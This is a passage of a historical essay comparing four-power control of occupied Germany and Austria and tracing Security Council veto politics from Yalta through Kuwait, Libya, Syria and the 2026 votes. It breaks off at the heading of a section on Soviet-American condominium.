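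American public opinion explains why the leaders signed such a vague agreement at Yalta. Roosevelt had told Stalin in 1943 that he could not publicly take part in deciding Poland's borders before the election, because there were several million Polish-American voters. Churchill said in Moscow that the Americans would find it easier to settle frontiers at an armistice than at a peace conference, because the president would not need the Senate's approval. On 1 March 1945 Roosevelt told Congress that Yalta should end spheres of influence. After that, it was hard for an American president to publicly acknowledge a Soviet sphere, even if he was willing to tolerate it.

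*Victims of Success?*, by the political scientist James Davis, examines the coalitions that won great wars between 1814 and 1945. The usual theory is that victors fall out because they compete for the spoils and begin to fear one another. Davis found that this theory fits only the coalition of 1945, and only partly, and that disputes over the principles of a settlement break up alliances more often. Spoils and principles are hard to separate in 1945, because the principle at stake in Poland was self-determination, and applying it would have denied Stalin his main prize.

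### Failure or stability

Trachtenberg, in *A constructed peace*, argues that Washington had largely accepted a Soviet sphere by the end of 1945 and that the dangerous conflict was over Germany. The diplomacy of that autumn fits his view. Molotov (1945), in *Telegram from the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs of the USSR*, told Stalin on 2 October that Britain was offering to send a new envoy to Romania and Bulgaria and to recognise both governments if he reported favourably. In December the Americans agreed to recognise Groza's government once it had taken in two opposition ministers, and they did so in February 1946, although neither minister had any power. Garson (2009), in *The Role of Eastern Europe in America's Containment Policy, 1945–1948*, likewise writes that the United States resigned itself to Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, and finds this ironic because it had first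 challenged that domination there.

If Trachtenberg is right, the powers first argued over eastern Europe, but it was not the main reason they became enemies. He overstates the point a little for Poland, where American protests were persistent, but no Western government considered using force to change the outcome.

The spheres had failed as a basis for cooperation by 1948. Under Litvinov's plan, separating the powers' interests was supposed to leave them free to work together elsewhere, but they stopped cooperating on almost everything. The division worked better as a way of avoiding war once neither side expected to change it. When Soviet tanks crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956, killing around 2,500 people, the United States condemned the invasion but did not intervene. It did the same when Soviet-led forces occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968. Trachtenberg dates a relatively stable peace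 only from about 1963, when the powers had in effect settled the German question, including whether West Germany would have nuclear weapons.

In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states declared Europe's borders inviolable in the Helsinki Final Act. The act gave the Soviet Union no right to intervene in eastern Europe, so its sphere of influence there still rested on force and on Western reluctance to fight. The sphere ended in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, declined to send troops against the movements that were removing communist governments in Poland, Czechoslovakia and elsewhere in the region.

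## Joint occupation: why four-power control failed in Germany and ended by agreement in Austria

By the summer of 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union were occupying both Germany and Austria. Each army held its own zone, and in each country a council of the four commanders was to manage matters that affected the whole country. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had confirmed the plan for zones in Germany at Yalta. The council for Germany stopped meeting in March 1948, and Germany split into two states the next year. The council for Austria met until 1955, when the four powers signed a treaty with a single Austrian government and withdrew.

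The two occupations are unusually easy to compare because they had the same occupiers and began in the same year. The comparison is limited, though, because Germany had nearly ten times as many people as Austria, and its industry and army had twice made it the strongest power in Europe.

### The Allied Control Council for Germany

The *Agreement between the Allies on Control Machinery in Germany* (CVCE, 1944) gave each commander supreme authority in his own zone. The Americans, British and Soviets drew it up in London in November 1944, and France joined them in 1945. The commanders exercised authority together only in "matters affecting Germany as a whole". Their joint decisions had to be unanimous, and the agreement had no procedure for breaking a deadlock. A commander who blocked a national measure could go on governing his zone as he liked, so deadlock did him little harm.

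The drafters had expected the council to work through a central German administration, and wrote in their report that they assumed one would exist from the outset (US State Department, Office of the Historian, 1944). But the Allies arrested the last German government in May 1945 and did not replace it. At Potsdam that summer, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to create central German departments for finance, transport, communications, foreign trade and industry. France, not the Soviet Union, was the first power to prevent a national administration. It had not been invited to Potsdam and wanted the Ruhr and the Rhineland separated from Germany first, so it vetoed the departments in the council that autumn.

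The four powers on the council were much better at agreeing on what to abolish than on what should replace it. They repealed Nazi laws, and in February 1947 they dissolved the state of Prussia.

### From reparations to the Berlin blockade

The Potsdam agreement required the occupiers to treat Germany as a single economy, but also to take reparations mainly from their own zones. The Soviet Union would also receive a quarter of the industrial equipment that the western zones did not need for peacetime production. In exchange for three-fifths of that share, it would send food, coal and other goods.

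The Soviets, whose country the war had devastated, took factories and goods from current production in their zone as reparations. The Americans and British were paying to feed their own zones. They wanted Germany's exports to pay for its imports before anyone took more reparations, because otherwise their taxpayers would in effect be paying for Soviet reparations. In May 1946 General Lucius Clay, the American deputy military governor, stopped dismantling factories for reparations in the American zone, pending an agreement among the four powers to run the German economy as a whole.

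The four powers did not agree, and in July 1946 the United States offered to merge its zone with any other. Only Britain accepted, and from January 1947 the two governed their zones as one economic area. The Soviet Union complained that this broke the Potsdam agreement, but it could not veto the merger because each commander was supreme in his own zone. That rule had made deadlock in the council bearable, and it also allowed the powers to act without the council.

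The four foreign ministers failed to agree on Germany's future in two long conferences in 1947. In February 1948 the Western powers met in London with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to plan a west German state, without inviting the Soviet Union. On 20 March the Soviet commander, Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, asked the Control Council what the London meeting had decided. When his colleagues would not tell him, Sokolovsky, who was chairing the session, declared that the council had in effect ceased to exist, closed the meeting and walked out.

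His colleagues were not sure he meant it. According to *Von der geteilten Kontrolle zur kontrollierten Teilung*, Clay suggested waiting two or three days to see whether the Soviets would still attend the committee below the council. Soviet officials also hinted that the council could resume if the West returned to the Potsdam decisions. Neither side wanted to be the one to abolish the council, but it never governed Germany again.

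Currency reform turned the rupture into a crisis. The old currency was almost worthless, and the four powers had argued for two years about how to replace it, including whether the Soviets could print some of the new notes in Leipzig. On 20 June the Western powers introduced the Deutsche Mark in their zones. Worthless old notes now threatened to flood the Soviet zone, so the Soviets announced their own new currency and claimed that it applied to all of Berlin. The Western powers then introduced the Deutsche Mark in their sectors of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone.

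On 24 June 1948, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to western Berlin. American and British aircraft supplied its two million people until the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949. By the end of that year, West Germany and East Germany each had a government.

### One government in Austria

The occupation of Austria began under almost the same rules as Germany's. According to *Agreements concerning Control Machinery and Zones of Occupation in Austria* (UK Treaty Series, 1946), the July 1945 agreement also created a council of four commanders, required unanimity and made each commander supreme in his zone, subject to their joint authority over the whole country.

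But Austria already had a government. In April 1945, without consulting the Western Allies, the Soviets had asked Karl Renner, a veteran socialist politician, to form one in Vienna. The Western powers suspected it was a puppet government and refused to deal with it as a national authority. They recognised it in October, after Renner brought in politicians from the western provinces.

The election of 25 November gave the Communists 5 per cent of the vote and four seats. They had expected 25 per cent, according to Country Studies' *The 1945 Election and Consolidation of the Austrian Government*. Afterwards the Soviets became more hostile to the government and the Western powers more supportive, but all four powers still recognised it.

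The agreements for Germany and Austria both promised new arrangements for a later stage of the occupation, but the four powers agreed on them only in Austria. On 28 June 1946 the four commanders there signed the Second Control Agreement, which reversed the effect of the veto on most laws.

Until then, an Austrian law had needed the approval of all four powers. Under the new agreement, an ordinary law took effect unless the council objected within 31 days of receiving it. Since the council's decisions still had to be unanimous, all four powers had to object to block one. Constitutional laws still needed the council's written approval.

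The difference is large. Suppose that each power dislikes 30 per cent of proposed laws and makes up its mind independently. The chance that a law survives is

(1 − 0.3)⁴ ≈ 24 per cent if all four must approve, and

1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99 per cent if all four must object.

The occupiers' opinions were not really independent, since the three Western powers usually voted together. But a single power that opposed everything would have blocked every law under the old rule, while under the new rule it could block a law only if the other three also objected.

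Moscow accepted the change partly because it wanted Austrian oil. In September 1945, Erhardt reported to Washington that the Americans had told an Austrian minister that any long-term deal over the country's resources would be invalid unless the council had examined it (*The United States Political Adviser for Austrian Affairs (Erhardt)*, 1945). The 1946 agreement exempted treaties between Austria and any one of the four powers, so the West could no longer block an oil deal in the council.

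The Soviets did not get their oil deal. Austria instead used the exemption to sign up for American aid, including the Marshall Plan, as Country Studies' *Austria's Integration with the West* points out. Moscow could not take its concession back, because the agreement stayed in force until all four powers revised or ended it.

### The nationalisation law, a worked example

Austrian politicians tried to nationalise much of the country's industry once under each rule. The provisional government adopted a law in September 1945, but the occupying powers refused their consent, according to the Austrian Parliament's verbatim record, *Stenographisches Protokoll. 30. Sitzung des Nationalrates der Republik Österreich* (1946). By July 1946 parliament had a new bill covering mines, heavy industry, oil and the largest banks.

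The Soviets objected because they wanted some of the same firms. The Potsdam agreement had awarded them German assets in eastern Austria, and German owners had bought or seized much of Austrian industry after Hitler annexed the country in 1938. On 6 July Vienna newspapers published a Soviet order taking over this property. The British commander protested that no Allied agreement supported the Soviet definition of a German asset, according to a minister's answer in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1946).

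On 23 July the Soviet commander, Colonel General Vladimir Kurasov, sent Chancellor Leopold Figl a list of firms to remove from the bill, including the Zistersdorf oil wells and the Danube Steamship Company. A second Soviet letter warned that the army would strictly punish any breach of its orders. On 26 July Figl read both letters to parliament, which adjourned for forty minutes and then passed the law.

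Kurasov had a respectable legal argument, because the new control agreement listed the disposal of German property among the subjects on which Austria could not act without the occupiers' prior written consent. He called a special meeting of the four powers, but the other three opposed his demand for a veto, and it ended in deadlock on 2 August, according to *Deadlock Reached* (1946), a report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian. The other three powers also held that Austria had wide latitude to decide which of its laws counted as constitutional laws. Because the four powers did not object unanimously, the law took effect that September.

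The same Soviet objection would have had a different result in Germany:

| | Germany, 1945–1948 | Austria before 28 June 1946 | Austria after 28 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes a national law | The four commanders | The Austrian government or parliament | The Austrian parliament |
| What requires unanimity | Passing the law | Approving the law | Objecting to an ordinary law |
| If only the Soviets object | No national law | No law | The law takes effect |
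| What the other three can do | Legislate separately in their zones | Negotiate with the Soviets | Let 31 days pass |

The Soviets still kept the firms in their own zone. When the council failed to act on German property, the agreement let each commander act alone where his troops were, and Kurasov blocked the nationalisation law in eastern Austria. Moscow ran several hundred businesses there until 1955. This was a serious loss for Austria, but the Western powers could bring the law into force elsewhere without splitting the country.

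Like the nationalisation law, a law cancelling transfers of property that Austrians had lost after the annexation took effect over Soviet opposition, according to JTA's *Austrian Government Passes Law Facilitating Return of Confiscated Jewish Property*. By 1953, more than 550 laws had done so, Country Studies reports. The four powers could still block a law if they all opposed it, and they vetoed one that would have forced some people living abroad who had recovered stolen property to sell it back to those who had taken it (JTA's *Jews in Austria Pleased with Big Four Veto of Pro Nazi Law*).

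The four powers were still meeting in Vienna in September 1948, during the Berlin blockade, though not amicably. In *The Minister in Austria (Erhardt) to the Secretary of State*, the American minister described an argument about whether Austria was prosecuting former Nazis properly. Western officials thought it often was not, but they "felt compelled to ignore the minor errors of the Austrian Government" because the Soviets were using those errors to attack it. Western protection kept the government in place but also made the occupiers less willing to supervise it.

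### The State Treaty

Talks on ending the occupation of Austria began in January 1947. The foreign ministers' deputies met 260 times over the next six years, according to Austria in USA's *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*, which draws on the historian Günter Bischof. A 1947 draft, published by the Office of the Historian, already forbids political or economic union with Germany in nearly the same words as the final treaty.

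German assets were the hardest issue to settle. Many Western officials feared that a large Soviet business empire would undermine Austria after the troops left. According to Knight, a historian of British policy in occupied Austria, this was the main reason the talks of 1947–48 failed. Yugoslavia also claimed part of southern Austria, with Soviet support until Stalin quarrelled with Tito.

In June 1949 the foreign ministers came close to a treaty on Austria, agreeing in outline that it would pay $150 million for most of the Soviet-held firms while Moscow kept oil and shipping interests. London and Vienna wanted to sign, but American military planners worried about leaving Austria without an army. By the time Washington was ready to sign, Moscow had lost interest. Soviet negotiators began raising minor claims, including one for dried peas that the Red Army had supplied to hungry Viennese in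 1945.

The Soviets had a military reason to stay in Austria. The peace treaties of 1947 allowed them to keep troops in Hungary and Romania to protect their supply lines to Austria, and withdrawing from Austria would have ended that right. At a conference in Berlin in early 1954, Austria offered to stay out of military alliances, but Molotov, again Soviet foreign minister, still insisted on keeping some troops in Austria until the powers had made peace with Germany.

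On 8 February 1955 Molotov dropped that condition and asked only for guarantees against another union of Austria and Germany. In April Chancellor Julius Raab led a delegation to Moscow and settled the rest in four days. Austria would declare itself permanently neutral, on the Swiss model. The Soviets would return the firms for $150 million in goods, the oil industry for ten million tons of crude over ten years, and the Danube shipping company for $2 million.

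The four powers and Austria signed the State Treaty in Vienna on 15 May 1955. The treaty does not mention neutrality. Austria wanted to adopt neutrality as a free state, so its parliament passed the constitutional law on neutrality on 26 October, the day after the deadline for the last foreign soldiers to leave. The Soviets had founded the Warsaw Pact, their military alliance in eastern Europe, on 14 May, which gave them another basis for keeping troops in Hungary and Romania.

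### Why the endings differed

Austria mattered less than Germany to all four powers. Knight finds that Britain had few fundamental strategic or economic interests there. Moscow also made little effort to keep its zone as a separate state. When Austrian communist leaders raised the idea of partition in February 1948, Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest associates, rejected it. The Soviets did not blockade Vienna that summer, although the city lay inside their zone and the Western powers' airfields were outside the city limits. This supports the view that they blockaded Berlin in response to Western policy in Germany, and not simply because they could.

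Austria mattered less to the powers than Germany did, and they may have accepted a weaker veto there for that reason, so it is also hard to say how much the voting rule achieved by itself. The rule also needed a national government whose laws the powers could allow, and Germany had none. Copying the rule in Germany would have required France to accept a central government and the Soviets to accept one that voters in the much more populous western zones would dominate, and neither was likely in 1946.

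Still, the rule itself had an effect. The Western powers could get most of what they wanted in Austria by not objecting, while in Germany they could get the policies they wanted only by leaving the common system. Each step they took outside it gave the Soviets a reason to do the same. Dividing Germany also removed a reason to cooperate, as Jervis argues.

Stalin's death in March 1953 may explain why the troops left in 1955 better than the voting rule, which had been in force for nine years. His successors soon relaxed the occupation, but they waited almost two years before offering to leave, and Molotov was still refusing in 1954. A more immediate change came in October 1954, when the Western powers agreed to let West Germany rearm and join NATO. This made it pointless to hold Austria as a bargaining counter against that decision, and raised the possibility that western Austria would be drawn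 into the alliance.

In return for withdrawing, Moscow got Austria's neutrality. Gerald Stourzh, whose *Um Einheit und Freiheit* is the standard history of the treaty, emphasises the Soviet interest in keeping Austria out of the Western military bloc. A neutral Austria, together with Switzerland, would separate NATO's forces in Germany from those in Italy. The West could accept this because Austria, with seven million people, was too small to change the balance of power whichever way it leaned. Stalin had proposed a united, neutral Germany in March 1952, and historians still argue about whether he was sincere. Even if he was, neither side could be confident that a country of about 70 million people with its own army would remain neutral.

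Bischof gives more credit to the Austrians. In *Austria in the First Cold War*, he argues that their leaders used the country's vulnerability to obtain Western aid and support. They had also long been willing to deal with Moscow directly. In August 1947 the foreign minister, Karl Gruber, was already recommending separate talks with the Soviets on German assets (Erhardt and Ginsburg, 1947, *The Minister in Austria (Erhardt) to the Secretary of State*). Yet this approach produced no treaty for eight years, so Austrian diplomacy seems to explain the treaty's terms better than its timing. Raab recognised the Soviet change of mind quickly and obtained better terms than those the powers had discussed in 1949, under which Austria would have lost much of its oil for decades.

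The most plausible explanation is therefore that a recognised government and the rule of 1946 kept Austria united while the Cold War was dividing Germany. On this account, Austria could still be neutralised as a single country when Moscow decided in 1955 that it would gain more by leaving.

### The joint bodies that survived in Berlin

Two four-power bodies in Berlin outlasted the Control Council by about forty years. One of them, the Berlin Air Safety Center, opened in the council's building in early 1946. It handled flights in the three air corridors between western Germany and Berlin, and in the airspace over the city. Controllers from all four powers worked in the same room and exchanged flight plans. The Soviet controllers stayed during the blockade, while Western aircraft flew in the supplies that defeated it. The center closed at the end of 1990, after Germany had reunited.

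In early 1962 the Soviets tried to reserve parts of the Berlin air corridors for their own aircraft, and the Western powers flew through them anyway. But neither side wanted a collision, and the controllers could pass on a flight plan without agreeing about who should govern Berlin.

Spandau prison held seven Nazi leaders whom the Nuremberg tribunal had sentenced to prison. From 1947, the four powers took turns guarding it, a month at a time. After 1966, the only prisoner left was Hitler's former deputy, Rudolf Hess. The Western governments came to favour releasing him on humanitarian grounds, but the Soviets refused.

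Both bodies lasted because they had a narrow task and a routine that required no new political decisions, but neither helped the powers settle anything else about Germany. At Spandau, disagreement even prolonged the joint work. Hess could be released only if all four powers consented, so one objection was enough to keep soldiers from four armies guarding him until he died there in 1987.

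## The permanent members of the Security Council from Kuwait to Libya and after

The governments that shared control of Germany and Austria after the Second World War also wrote a unanimity rule into the United Nations Charter, which 50 countries signed in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. The control councils were temporary, but the Charter gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto with no time limit.

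### From four policemen to the veto

In the spring of 1942 Roosevelt told Molotov that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China should police the world after the war, and that all other countries, including France, should disarm. He later accepted an organisation in which small states had seats too. France became the fifth permanent member largely because Britain wanted another strong country in western Europe.

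The Soviet Union wanted a veto over everything, while Britain thought that a state should not vote on its own disputes. At Yalta they and the United States agreed on a compromise that became Article 27 of the UN Charter. Any nine of the Council's fifteen members can decide a procedural question (seven of eleven until 1965). Any other proposal needs nine votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote, and use its veto, when the Council considers sanctions or force. Because Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, the five permanent members can help to bind every other state, while each can veto any decision that would bind it.

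The small states tried to narrow the veto at San Francisco. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, proposed removing it from the peaceful settlement of disputes, so that no single power could stop the Council from recommending a solution. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the New York research group Security Council Report, recounts that the American senator Tom Connally told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his own copy of the draft. Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Most of the delegations taking part did not vote against it, but few of them were willing to risk having no organisation at all.

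The Charter promised the small states that the UN would consider within ten years whether to hold a conference to review it. The UN has never held one. Any amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members, so any one of them can block a change to the veto.

### How the Council differs from the Concert

The Concert of Europe had no veto, so one power's objection did not make action by the others illegal. A power could also stand aside, as three of the five did over Antwerp in 1832. In the Security Council, a permanent member's "no" vote defeats a proposal even if the other fourteen members support it. States can still act without the Council, but the Charter forbids them to use force except to defend themselves or another state against an armed attack.

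A permanent member can also stand aside by abstaining. The Charter seems to require all five to vote in favour, but since 1946 the Council has not counted an abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. Abstaining carries a risk that the Concert's members did not face, because once the Council has authorised something without an end date, it can withdraw the authority only by another vote, which any permanent member can veto. The lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993, and it later mattered in Iraq and Libya.

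### Kuwait and the years of agreement

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. That day the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, and four days later it imposed sanctions. On 29 November, Resolution 678 authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

The Soviet Union had armed Iraq for years, but it now needed Western money and voted for the resolution authorizing force. China, still isolated after killing protesters in Beijing in 1989, abstained, and President George H. W. Bush received its foreign minister at the White House the day after the vote. Yemen voted against the resolution and soon lost most of its American aid. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991 and stopped without trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, which helped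 reassure the powers that had let the resolution pass.

UN records show how much the Council changed. The Council numbers its resolutions in a single sequence, and the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026) covers them from resolution 1 in January 1946 to resolution 2815 in January 2026. The table combines these numbers with the veto counts in *Living with the Veto* and reports of the 2026 votes.

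| Period | Resolutions adopted | Average per year | Proposals vetoed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 646 | 15 | 193 | 4.4 |
| 1990–1999 | 638 | 64 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2000–2014 | 911 | 61 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 2015–2024 | 572 | 57 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 44 | 44 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2026, to 30 November | 28 | – | 3 | – |

The Council adopted almost as many resolutions in the 1990s as in the previous 44 years. It created war crimes tribunals and authorised missions in Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia. But agreement among the five permanent members did not always help the people affected. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the Council voted unanimously to cut its force there to about 270.

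### Kosovo and Iraq

In 1998 Serbian forces were fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, a province of Serbia, and driving civilians from their homes. The Council imposed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia and demanded a ceasefire, but Russia made clear that it would veto any use of force. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 without asking the Council for permission.

Two days later Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution demanding an immediate halt to the attack. It lost by 12 votes to 3, with only Russia, China and Namibia in favour. The defeat embarrassed Russia, and supporters of the war took it as a sign of approval. But the Council did not authorise the attack by declining to condemn it, and the United States, Britain and France could have vetoed the draft anyway.

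NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia lasted 78 days and ended with a settlement that Russia had helped to negotiate. On 10 June the Council adopted Resolution 1244 by 14 votes to 0, with China abstaining. It put Kosovo under UN administration, protected by a largely NATO force, and reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over the province. Russia had restored the Council's role, but only after NATO had won. When Kosovo declared independence in 2008 with American, British and French support, Russia complained that the three countries were ignoring the resolution.

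The dispute over Iraq divided the Western members as well. In November 2002 all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Britain, Spain and the United States then sought a second resolution to clear the way for war. They gave up on 17 March 2003, short of the nine votes needed and with France promising a veto. The invasion began three days later.

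Britain argued that the authority to use force under Resolution 678 had never expired, and that Iraq's breach of the 1991 ceasefire terms had revived it. Most international lawyers rejected this argument because it meant that the Council had already approved the invasion of Iraq when it voted to free Kuwait. The argument also gave Russia and China a reason to be careful about open-ended authorisations.

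Yet in May 2003 France, Russia and China voted for Resolution 1483, which lifted sanctions on Iraq and recognised the occupying powers' authority there. The Council adopted 67 resolutions that year. Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics* later discussed the quarrels over Iraq and Syria and concluded that the members were divided on only a few issues and otherwise worked largely by consensus.

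### Libya, March to October 2011

In February 2011 protests against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, became an armed revolt. The Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March Gaddafi's forces were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he had promised to show no mercy. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone.

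Resolution 1973, of 17 March, went further and authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and "civilian populated areas under threat of attack". It ruled out only "a foreign occupation force of any form". It did not mention removing the government and had no end date. Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained.

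French, British and American forces began bombing on 19 March, and NATO soon took command. The bombing quickly stopped the advance of Gaddafi's forces on Benghazi. In April Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint newspaper article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The rebels rejected an African Union plan for a ceasefire because it would have left him in place. Despite the arms embargo, France dropped weapons to rebels south-west of Tripoli, and Qatar sent weapons and trainers. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October a NATO air strike hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebel fighters killed him.

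NATO governments argued that civilians would be in danger for as long as Gaddafi's army was fighting. That is a fair description of the spring, but it is less convincing for the autumn, when rebels were shelling Sirte, a town loyal to Gaddafi, and NATO was still bombing its defenders. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the intervention had "drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change". Russia and China could do little about it, because ending the mandate early required a new resolution, which three of the governments running the war could veto.

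### Did Libya cause the vetoes on Syria?

On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a European draft condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. The draft raised the possibility of sanctions but not of force. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that Syria could not be considered "separately from the Libyan experience". The two powers vetoed further drafts in February and July 2012. By March 2026, according to Security Council Report, Russia had vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria, ten of them with China.

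Moscow and Beijing had some reason to feel deceived. They had let through a resolution to protect civilians, and the countries using it had helped to overthrow a government. India, Brazil and South Africa had also complained about how NATO used its mandate in Libya, even though South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973. All three abstained on the October draft, although they had no naval base or major ally to protect in Syria.

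But Russia knew that the authority was broad and chose not to block it, so "deceived" is too strong. When Churkin explained Russia's abstention in March, he complained that nobody had answered its questions about how states would enforce the no-fly zone and what limits on force would apply. Russia could not have known, however, that the three Western powers would decide to keep fighting until Gaddafi fell.

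The February 2012 draft resolution on Syria suggests that Libya was not the main reason for the Russian and Chinese vetoes. Its sponsors added a statement that nothing in it authorised the use of force, which should have made it much easier to accept if the two had mainly feared another Libya. India and South Africa then voted in favour, as did every other member except Russia and China.

Russia had other reasons to protect Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Syria bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval facility at Tartus, and in 2015 Russia sent its air force to fight for Assad. Russia also vetoed resolutions that would have extended an inquiry into chemical weapons and limited its power to close aid routes, though neither measure could have led to a NATO bombing campaign. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) observes that the Council showed considerable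 unity over Syria after Assad fell in December 2024. Russia no longer had a government in Syria to defend, although the memory of Libya had not changed.

Russia and China had also begun to resist this kind of resolution before 2011, jointly vetoing drafts on repression in Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008. China's motives are less clear than Russia's. It had little at stake in Syria and joined ten of Russia's eighteen vetoes on Syria, so its general objection to removing governments, which the intervention in Libya strengthened, may explain more of its behaviour.

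The five permanent members continued to cooperate on other conflicts after the 2011 intervention in Libya. They supported new military missions in Mali in 2012 and eastern Congo in 2013, and in September 2013 they agreed on the removal of Syria's chemical weapons. The Council adopted 84 per cent of its resolutions unanimously between 2014 and 2023. That share fell to 65 per cent in 2024 and 61 per cent in 2025, long after the Libya intervention and following Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

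The intervention in Libya probably ended the willingness of Russia and China to abstain on open-ended force against a government that had not agreed to it. The Council has not since authorised force against a recognised government over its objections. The two have continued to abstain in other circumstances. In 2025 they let through a force to fight gangs in Haiti, which countries in the region supported, and one for Gaza, which Arab states and the Palestinian Authority backed. Without the intervention in Libya, Russia would very likely still have vetoed the resolutions on Syria, though it might have had fewer sympathisers in October 2011.

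### The Council in 2025 and 2026

By the time of Russia's veto on 30 October 2026, permanent members had cast at least 323 vetoes in public meetings. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 320 up to 7 April, and the rest came that autumn. Since 1990 Russia has cast 44, the United States 27 and China 20. Britain and France have cast none since December 1989, when they joined the United States in vetoing a resolution that criticized the US invasion of Panama.

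The three Western powers are no longer always on the same side. In February 2025 the United States drafted a resolution calling for a swift end to the war in Ukraine without mentioning Ukraine's territorial integrity. Russia vetoed two European amendments and then voted for the American text, while Britain and France abstained. In June and September the United States vetoed draft resolutions on Gaza that the other fourteen members supported.

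Vetoes in 2025 were at their lowest level since 2021, according to the United Nations, but this is weak evidence of better relations because governments often drop a draft when they expect a veto. The United Nations also recorded Myanmar's delegate telling the General Assembly that "de facto vetoes" were paralysing the Council's work on Myanmar, which has been in civil war since a coup in 2021.

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February, dominated the first half of 2026. On 7 April Russia and China vetoed a draft from Bahrain that encouraged states to escort ships through the Strait of Hormuz. They objected that it ignored the American and Israeli attacks. They also said it could be read as permission to use force without clear limits, a complaint similar to the one they had made about Libya. A second draft, on clearing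 mines from the strait, had 138 co-sponsors, but Bahrain and the United States never put it to a vote. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes both episodes and reports that only 8 of the 14 resolutions adopted by the end of June were unanimous.

On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Edith Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, Associated Press, 2026). The same dispute had kept the Council from appointing chairs for any of its sanctions committees in the first half of the year, because members approve all the chairs as a package.

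The October veto concerned Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed after 1975. The UN sent a mission there in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a vote on the territory's future, but the vote never took place. The United States proposed that the mission close in April 2027 and that the Council endorse autonomy under Moroccan rule as the only feasible solution. According to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026), Russia vetoed the plan, which had 11 votes, and then proposed a simple one-year extension, which won only three. The mission's mandate expired the next day. The indigenous Sahrawis, who had no vote in the Council, lost the mission without getting a referendum or a settlement.

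Small states have found one modest way to respond to vetoes. In 2022 Liechtenstein led a successful campaign for a rule that the General Assembly must meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the Assembly debated the veto on Iran under this rule on 1 October 2026. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, but every power that has cast one since the rule took effect has chosen to explain its vote there.

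The five have also failed so far to agree on a successor to Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. In 2006 and 2016 the Council had chosen by early October. This time it held its tenth straw poll on 30 November. Associated Press' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was still no agreement, with eight candidates in the race.

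### What the five still agree on

The permanent members still cooperate most easily where none of them is protecting an ally and the local government accepts the UN's presence. For many years they also agreed on sanctions against North Korea and Iran. In June 2026 the Council unanimously renewed its political mission in Afghanistan and its observer force between Israel and Syria, and asked for regular reports on the prosecution of people who attack peacekeepers. On 30 November it unanimously renewed the panel of experts monitoring sanctions on al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group, and the authority to search ships for the group's weapons (Xinhua, *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee*, 2026).

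Some unanimous votes only postpone a dispute. In September the Council extended sanctions on Sudan for about four weeks to allow more time for talks. The United States wanted to widen the arms embargo from Darfur to the whole country, but Russia, China and Sudan objected, Xinhua reported in *UN Security Council approves technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026).

The five also agree on missions more readily than they pay for them. In November 2025 the United States owed the peacekeeping budget $2.37 billion, China $697 million and Russia $193 million. When the Council unanimously renewed its mission in the Central African Republic a year later, it cut the maximum number of soldiers by 2,046, to 12,000, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026). The United States had been pressing for a smaller force and for the mission to hand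 more of its work to the country's government.

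## Soviet–American cooperation and the charge of condominium

For most of the Security Council's first 45 years, the United States and the Soviet Union were far stronger than its other three permanent members. They usually blocked each other's proposals in the Council, but other governments, including some of their allies, also worried about what the two might agree on without them.

### What a condominium of two would involve

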